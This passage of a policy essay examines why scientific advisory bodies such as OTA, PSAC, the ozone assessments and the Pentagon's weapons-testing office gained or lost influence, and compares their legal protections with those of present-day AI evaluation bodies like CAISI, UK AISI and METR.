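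These studies also help with the invented example of an analyst who gave an evaluation a 30% chance of having changed a government order. In Brazil, the session explained about a quarter of the letters among mayors who attended. In the US cities, the adoption rate for successful measures was 30%, compared with 25% for unsuccessful ones, so a good result explains perhaps a sixth of the successful measures that cities adopted, though that estimate is very uncertain. A starting figure of 20% therefore seems more defensible than 30%, even for a cheap and uncontroversial policy. When the analyst then finds that the order cites the evaluation, her confidence rises to

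$$\frac{0.2\times0.8}{0.2\times0.8+0.8\times0.4}\approx0.33$$

instead of the earlier 46%.

She might reasonably start higher for AI, especially if officials had asked the evaluators a specific question and were waiting for the answer. Officials' limited knowledge of AI is a weaker reason. In the formula for updating beliefs, a less certain official has a larger $v_0$ and so gives more weight to a new study, but officials who know little may not be less certain. The policymakers whom Vivalt and Coville surveyed were more certain than researchers about programmes they knew less well.

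## What gave earlier scientific advisory bodies influence, and what took it away?

Earlier scientific advisers had the most influence when officials had a decision to make and could follow the advice without giving up much. Politicians easily got rid of advisory bodies once they had other advisers or wanted the money, and good work rarely saved those bodies. Legal protection helped only a little. The Pentagon's weapons-testing office, the closest parallel to an AI safety institute, has a legal duty to report to Congress, but in 2025 the defense secretary cut most of its staff and budget anyway.

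### Three conditions for useful advice

Cash, Clark and colleagues (2002), in *Salience, Credibility, Legitimacy and Boundaries*, looked at how decision-makers used research on water, farming, fisheries and El Niño forecasts. They concluded that advice needs three qualities:

- **Credibility:** the people using it believe it is technically sound.
- **Salience:** it bears on a choice they face and arrives in time.
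- **Legitimacy:** they think the process was fair and took account of the people affected.

All three depend on the user's perception, so two audiences can judge the same report differently. An official who can't check the science will often judge it by who took part or by whether the organisation has been right before.

Advice has to meet a minimum on each condition, and doing well on one doesn't make up for falling short on another. The Global Biodiversity Assessment of 1995 involved 1,100 scientists and other experts, but the members of the biodiversity treaty it was meant for had not asked for it, had little interest in its questions, and largely ignored it. The conditions can also conflict. Advisers who consult officials closely will ask more useful questions, but their answers may look political.

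This framework is too easy to apply with hindsight. If officials ignore a report, someone can always say it wasn't salient enough. Cash and colleagues show that minimum levels exist, but not where they lie. The framework also addresses only whether people use advice, not whether they keep the adviser.

### How Congress closed its technology office

Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) in 1972 to study technical questions for its committees. The office produced nearly 800 reports, all at committees' request, and released them to Congress and the public at the same time, according to The Scientist's *Can the Office of Technology Assessment Be Privatized?*. Six senators and six representatives, divided equally between the parties, sat on its board.

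OTA survived for 23 years by being careful. One director lasted less than a year because Congress disliked where he was taking the office. His successor, John Gibbons, kept it out of controversy. In *The Politics of Expertise in Congress*, Bimber argues that how experts behave depends on the institution they work for. Experts who serve a single president have a reason to take his side. OTA served both parties and many committees that disagreed with each other, so it was safest not to tell any of them what to do.

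In 1991, a joint project of a conservative and a centrist think tank found that members of both parties considered the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) highly credible, largely because it avoided firm stands on policy. But Cato Unbound's *The Political Economy of Expertise* (2019), which describes that project, also quotes Bimber's view that OTA had a less formal place in policymaking than Congress's other support agencies. Committees could ignore OTA reports they didn't like, and according to *The Scientist*, the reports only occasionally had a clear, identifiable impact.

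Republicans won control of Congress in 1994 and closed the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) in September 1995. They wanted to save money, but AIP's *Pessimistic Outlook for Office of Technology Assessment* (1995) gives OTA's budget as $22 million, less than 1% of the $2.4 billion for the whole legislative branch. Senate leaders were trying to cut $200 million from the legislative budget, so closing OTA could supply about a ninth of the savings. It would also show that Congress was willing to cut its own budget.

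*The Death of an Agency* (Bimber, 1998) argues that Congress chose to close the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) because it had a tiny budget, little political visibility and no constituency to defend it. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Office of Technology Assessment* likewise calls short-term political symbolism by far the main reason for the closure.

Some members of Congress also suspected OTA of bias. That can't fully explain why it closed, because the Republican senators Chuck Grassley and Ted Stevens defended it and the Democrat Harry Reid strongly criticized it. But several votes on saving the office were close, so even a minor grievance could have decided the result.

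The other argument was that OTA duplicated work available elsewhere. Congress's later behaviour counts against this. *The Office of Technology Assessment* (Sargent, 2020) reports that GAO, Congress's auditor, produced 16 technology assessments between 2002 and 2019. In 2019, at Congress's direction, GAO set up a new office for such work and planned to increase its analysts from 49 to 140. Congress probably wouldn't have paid for this if it had always had enough technical advice, though its need for advice may also have grown.

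OTA did well on all three of Cash and colleagues' conditions. Both parties trusted it and sat on its board, and it answered questions that committees had asked. But no one stood to lose enough from its closure to prevent it.

### The scientists who lost the president

The President's Science Advisory Committee (PSAC) advised only one person, the president, who had the power to act on its advice. President Eisenhower created it in 1957, after the Soviet satellite Sputnik frightened the country. According to a paper in the Ford Presidential Library, his first two science advisers, James Killian and George Kistiakowsky, could see him whenever they needed to and routinely attended National Security Council meetings.

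Stever's *In War and Peace* (2002) credits the White House scientists of those years with early recommendations that led to NASA and to better missiles, and with killing "some truly bad ideas". *Advice and Dissent*, by the physicists Joel Primack and Frank von Hippel, explains that a president would want such advisers because government agencies tend to recommend whatever suits them, and PSAC could tell the president when they were doing it.

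By 1969 relations between the president and his Science Advisory Committee (PSAC) had deteriorated. President Nixon wanted to build Safeguard, a system to shoot down incoming missiles, and made it known that he relied on the Defense Department for technical advice about it. Former PSAC members and science advisers then criticised the plan before Congress, and one senator said he could find no former science adviser who supported deployment. PSAC members and consultants also opposed a supersonic airliner the administration wanted. In late 1972 the committee met to discuss how to improve its relations with the president and learned that he was disbanding it.

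PSAC had been losing influence since the Kennedy administration, when the National Security Council got a much larger staff of its own. Stever, who ran the National Science Foundation and took over much of the science adviser's job, calls it "simplistic" to blame only the scientists' public dispute with Nixon over missiles. Their agenda had moved towards subjects such as food, the environment and car emissions, where they shared less expertise and the answers were less clear. Lyndon Johnson had also begun to lose confidence in them during the Vietnam War.

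The dates support Stever. If the missile dispute had been enough by itself, Nixon could have abolished PSAC in 1969, but he waited more than three years. Public dissent probably gave him a reason to abolish it, and its declining usefulness meant he lost little by doing so. A president who still depended on the committee for advice about missiles might have put up with the embarrassment.

The PSAC scientists' testimony made them more credible in Congress because it showed senators that they were independent, but Nixon saw it as disloyal. Keeping advice confidential is the usual way to avoid this problem, but it lets officials misreport the advice. *Invoking the Experts*, a chapter of Primack and von Hippel's book, opens with a Pentagon official citing an expert committee's report as support for Safeguard. Sidney Drell, a member of that committee, replied that it had not made the recommendations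 the official seemed to attribute to it.

No law prevented Nixon from reorganising the White House science offices. Congress had 60 days to respond to his plan and did nothing. One congressman told Stever, "I guess the president can organize his White House any way he wants."

### Why ozone scientists got a stronger treaty

Scientists reached a consensus on both ozone depletion and climate change, but governments responded very differently. Governments agreed in the Montreal Protocol of 1987 to halve their production and use of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals then common in spray cans and refrigerators. Twenty years later, global emissions of ozone-depleting chemicals had fallen by over 95%. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), founded in 1988, informed the negotiations that led to the Kyoto Protocol of 1997. The United States refused to ratify Kyoto, and many countries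 that ratified it missed their targets or had none.

Scientific advice deserves some credit for the Montreal Protocol. According to the National Academies' *Case Studies of Global Change Assessments*, the early ozone studies could not support an international agreement, partly because American and British scientists had each written their own. A 1985 assessment brought together hundreds of scientists from many countries. The National Academies' committee says it was essential to breaking ten years of deadlock and had a decisive influence on the debate.

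In *Of Montreal and Kyoto*, Sunstein (2007) puts more weight on costs and benefits. Two parts of the US government estimated that damage to the ozone layer would cause more than five million additional skin-cancer deaths by 2165. Replacing CFCs was so cheap by comparison that the United States would have gained from doing it alone. Prominent studies of Kyoto, however, suggested that the United States would pay far more than it gained.

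Countries responded differently to the same ozone science, which supports Sunstein's argument. The United States banned most CFC spray cans in 1978. European governments thought the evidence was too speculative, and Britain, where one of the world's largest CFC producers strongly influenced the government, was among the most reluctant to act.

Substitutes for CFCs also became available at a convenient time. Pielke's *Technological Chicken and Regulatory Egg* puts the American company DuPont's share of the world CFC market in the late 1970s at about a quarter. DuPont had fought regulation, but in 1986 it supported international limits, apparently because it was making progress on safer chemicals. It may also have wanted to protect its reputation, or seen a chance to beat its foreign rivals in a new market. All this happened within about two years of the big assessment and the discovery of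 a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica, so their effects are hard to separate.

A simple model shows how science and substitutes work together. Suppose a government thinks a warning is right with probability $p$, that acting would then prevent harm worth $H$, and that acting costs $C$. It should act if

$$pH>C,\qquad\text{or}\qquad p>\frac{C}{H}$$

If acting costs 40 and would prevent a harm of 100, the government needs to be more than 40% sure of the harm to justify acting. If a substitute cuts the cost to 5, it only needs to be more than 5% sure. The same report can therefore fail to prompt action one year and succeed the next, without any improvement in the science. But governments still rely on scientists to estimate how likely the harm is ($p$) and how large it would be ($H$). Without those estimates, governments would have had no reason to restrict CFCs, and DuPont would have had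 little reason to develop substitutes.

Climate change is also a much larger problem than ozone depletion. Magraw (2008) objected to Sunstein's comparison of the two, arguing that far more human activities affect the climate and that cost-benefit analysis can't meaningfully be applied to it. He is right about the first point, since a few companies made most CFCs while almost everyone burns fossil fuels. His second objection is weaker because Sunstein was explaining what governments did, and governments may act on a cost estimate even if it is a bad one.

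### Binding limits brought in the engineers

The Montreal Protocol made later scientific advice more useful by requiring new assessments in time for members' meetings, so each report reached members when they had decisions to make. The treaty also changed what companies wanted from the experts.

Issues in Science and Technology's *The Technology Assessment Approach to Climate Change* contrasts the technical advice given before and after the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that limited CFCs. In 1979 a RAND study put the largest feasible cut in American CFC use at 25%, and a National Academy of Sciences study put it at 50%. Both studies reinforced the industry's claim that cuts would be difficult, and supporters of regulation lacked the technical knowledge to rebut it.

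After 1987, companies that used CFCs faced compulsory cuts and needed help. They sent some of their best engineers to a panel on alternatives. The panel repeatedly found that the world could make the cuts faster than people had believed. Rival companies had different interests, so their engineers could catch each other's exaggerations. The panel at first excluded experts from CFC producers because negotiators remembered how long these firms had obstructed controls.

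The IPCC relied on academics and officials for the equivalent work on greenhouse gases, with few experts from industry. Government representatives negotiated the summaries line by line. This made the process fairer to governments, but the advice on cutting emissions was broad and vague. The IPCC also had to work to be seen as legitimate in poorer countries. In its second report, the share of authors from the Southern Hemisphere ranged from about 5% in one working group to 25% in another.

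The National Academies' committee found that the IPCC had substantial influence over policy debates and that many public officials accepted it as a credible source. This influence was conceptual, in that governments came to accept that climate change was a real problem long before they agreed to pay for a solution.

### The Pentagon's weapons testers

The Pentagon's Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) does work much like an AI safety institute's. Congress created it in 1983 to check independently whether weapons worked before soldiers had to rely on them. M16 rifles had malfunctioned in Vietnam, and an anti-aircraft gun, the Sergeant York, had failed its tests embarrassingly. In 1986 Congress strengthened the law to include firing live ammunition at weapons systems, because earlier tests of whether the Bradley armoured vehicle could survive an attack had been unrealistic,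 according to POGO's *Cuts to DOT&E Weapons Testing Put Troops at Risk*.

In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office to shrink to 30 civilians, 15 military staff and one senior leader. He argued that it slowed weapons delivery and carried out "redundant, nonessential, non-statutory functions", as Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD's Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of 'Honest Broker'* reported. The Pentagon also ended all of an outside research institute's work for the office.

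GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) shows how quickly the office shrank, and that it later recovered a little:

| | Before the cuts | After | Later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authorised civilian posts | 89 (May 2025) | 30 (June 2025) | 45 (January 2026) |
| Weapons programmes it oversees | 265 (fiscal 2024) | 173 (fiscal 2025) | – |

GAO found that several factors shortened the list of programmes, so the job cuts don't fully explain the change. But some remaining staff had more work than they could handle, or oversaw weapons they lacked the expertise to judge. In February 2026 the office was overseeing only 15 of roughly 110 fast-track weapons programmes, according to Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026). Congress had given the office $10.6 million two years earlier to oversee more of them.

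The law did help protect the office, which still exists and in March 2026 issued its annual report, citing the law that requires one. But Hegseth made deep cuts by targeting "non-statutory" work, meaning work Congress had not explicitly required. GAO suggested that Congress consider whether it needs to write oversight of fast-track and classified programmes into law.

The public then lost access to the office's reports, which can now be read only with a Defense Department access card. In August 2026 two members of Congress complained that the office had removed them from its public website, including some that had been there for years. A defence official said foreign adversaries could use AI to work out the American military's weaknesses from the reports. Military Times noted that the law requires the office to publish its annual reports online. It put the cuts to the office at about 74%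 of the staff and nearly 80% of the budget.

This worry is reasonable for new reports, and the Pentagon could address it by removing sensitive details. It is a much weaker reason to withdraw old reports, which any serious adversary will have already copied.

A policy analyst at Taxpayers for Common Sense, which campaigns against wasteful spending, called it "suspicious" that the cuts came before the Pentagon proposed a $1.5 trillion budget. There is little public evidence that a particular test result provoked them. Still, the same department buys the weapons and pays the tester, so the more the tester's findings matter to a purchase, the more reason officials have to want control over it. OTA offended few people, but its problem was that few people needed it.

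### How well protected are the AI bodies?

The AI bodies have less legal protection than the Pentagon's testers, with the partial exception of those in the EU.

| Body | Basis in law | Who controls publication | Access to what it tests | Who must respond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pentagon test office | Yes, since 1983 | The Pentagon, despite a legal duty to publish | The government is the customer | Congress gets the reports but can ignore them |
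| CAISI | None, though a bill is before Congress | The White House, which halted its model assessments | Developers' consent, except for open models | Nobody |
| UK AISI | None | The institute, as long as ministers allow it | Developers' consent, except for open models | Nobody |
| EU scientific panel | The AI Act | Its alerts go to the AI Office | The Commission can demand it | The Commission must decide whether to investigate |
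| METR | None, as a private nonprofit | METR, but companies can redact some findings | Developers' consent, except for open models | Nobody |

A law establishing CAISI would prevent a president from abolishing it at will, as was possible with PSAC. To protect it from what happened to DOT&E, Congress would also need to specify which models the centre must test and which results it must publish, and keep paying for the staff. Even a detailed law depends on someone enforcing it, as the missing weapons reports show.

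The president listened to Killian and Kistiakowsky partly because he could trust them to be discreet, and CAISI may be useful to the White House for the same reason. But outsiders can't check advice that stays secret. OTA avoided this problem by giving its reports to politicians and the public on the same day. A testing institute could do the same, but it would have to leave out details that could help an attacker.

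CAISI has a harder time establishing legitimacy than UK AISI or the EU's panel because it mostly published tests of Chinese models, under an administration that wanted American ones to win. Even if its measurements were accurate, a Chinese official would have little reason to think the process fair. The early ozone studies had a similar problem, which scientists solved by writing one assessment together. The International AI Safety Report takes the same approach to AI, but no treaty members are waiting to act on it.

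In some ways, regulating AI looks more like protecting the ozone layer than limiting climate change. A government would have few firms to deal with, because only a handful of companies build frontier models. Most of them are in the United States, which used nearly half of the world's CFCs in the mid-1970s. But the difficulty of following an evaluator's advice varies widely. If the evaluator finds a flaw that engineers can fix in a day, the situation resembles ozone after substitutes for CFCs became available. If it advises a company to stop training its best model, the company has no substitute to sell, and its government may worry about losing to China. This fits the record so far, in which developers have readily patched flaws and no American state has required a pause.

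### Where the comparison fails

AI changes much faster than anything the older bodies studied. Ozone assessments came out about every four years and IPCC reports about every five, which was often enough because CFCs behave the same way from one decade to the next. If METR's time horizon keeps doubling every 129 days, it will double 11 times in four years. An AI evaluator that reported every four years, as the ozone panels did, would describe models that nobody used any more. It can't easily copy the older bodies' broad participation either, since hundreds of scientists from many countries would struggle to agree on findings in the few weeks before a release.

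Speed also makes it harder to earn credibility. Officials often trust advisers who have been right before, but they have had only a few years to see whether AI evaluators' warnings come true. The ozone scientists could point to a hole over Antarctica, while evaluators mostly warn about harm that has not happened yet and will not happen if companies fix the problem in time.

The largest difference is who controls what is being studied. In 1974, Sherwood Rowland and Mario Molina were the first to propose that CFCs threatened the ozone layer. They didn't need DuPont's permission, and other scientists could check their claim by measuring the atmosphere. The Pentagon's testers work for the customer, who can refuse to buy a weapon that hasn't been tested. An AI developer can sell a model to millions of people without any government buying it, and can deny evaluators access to it before release.
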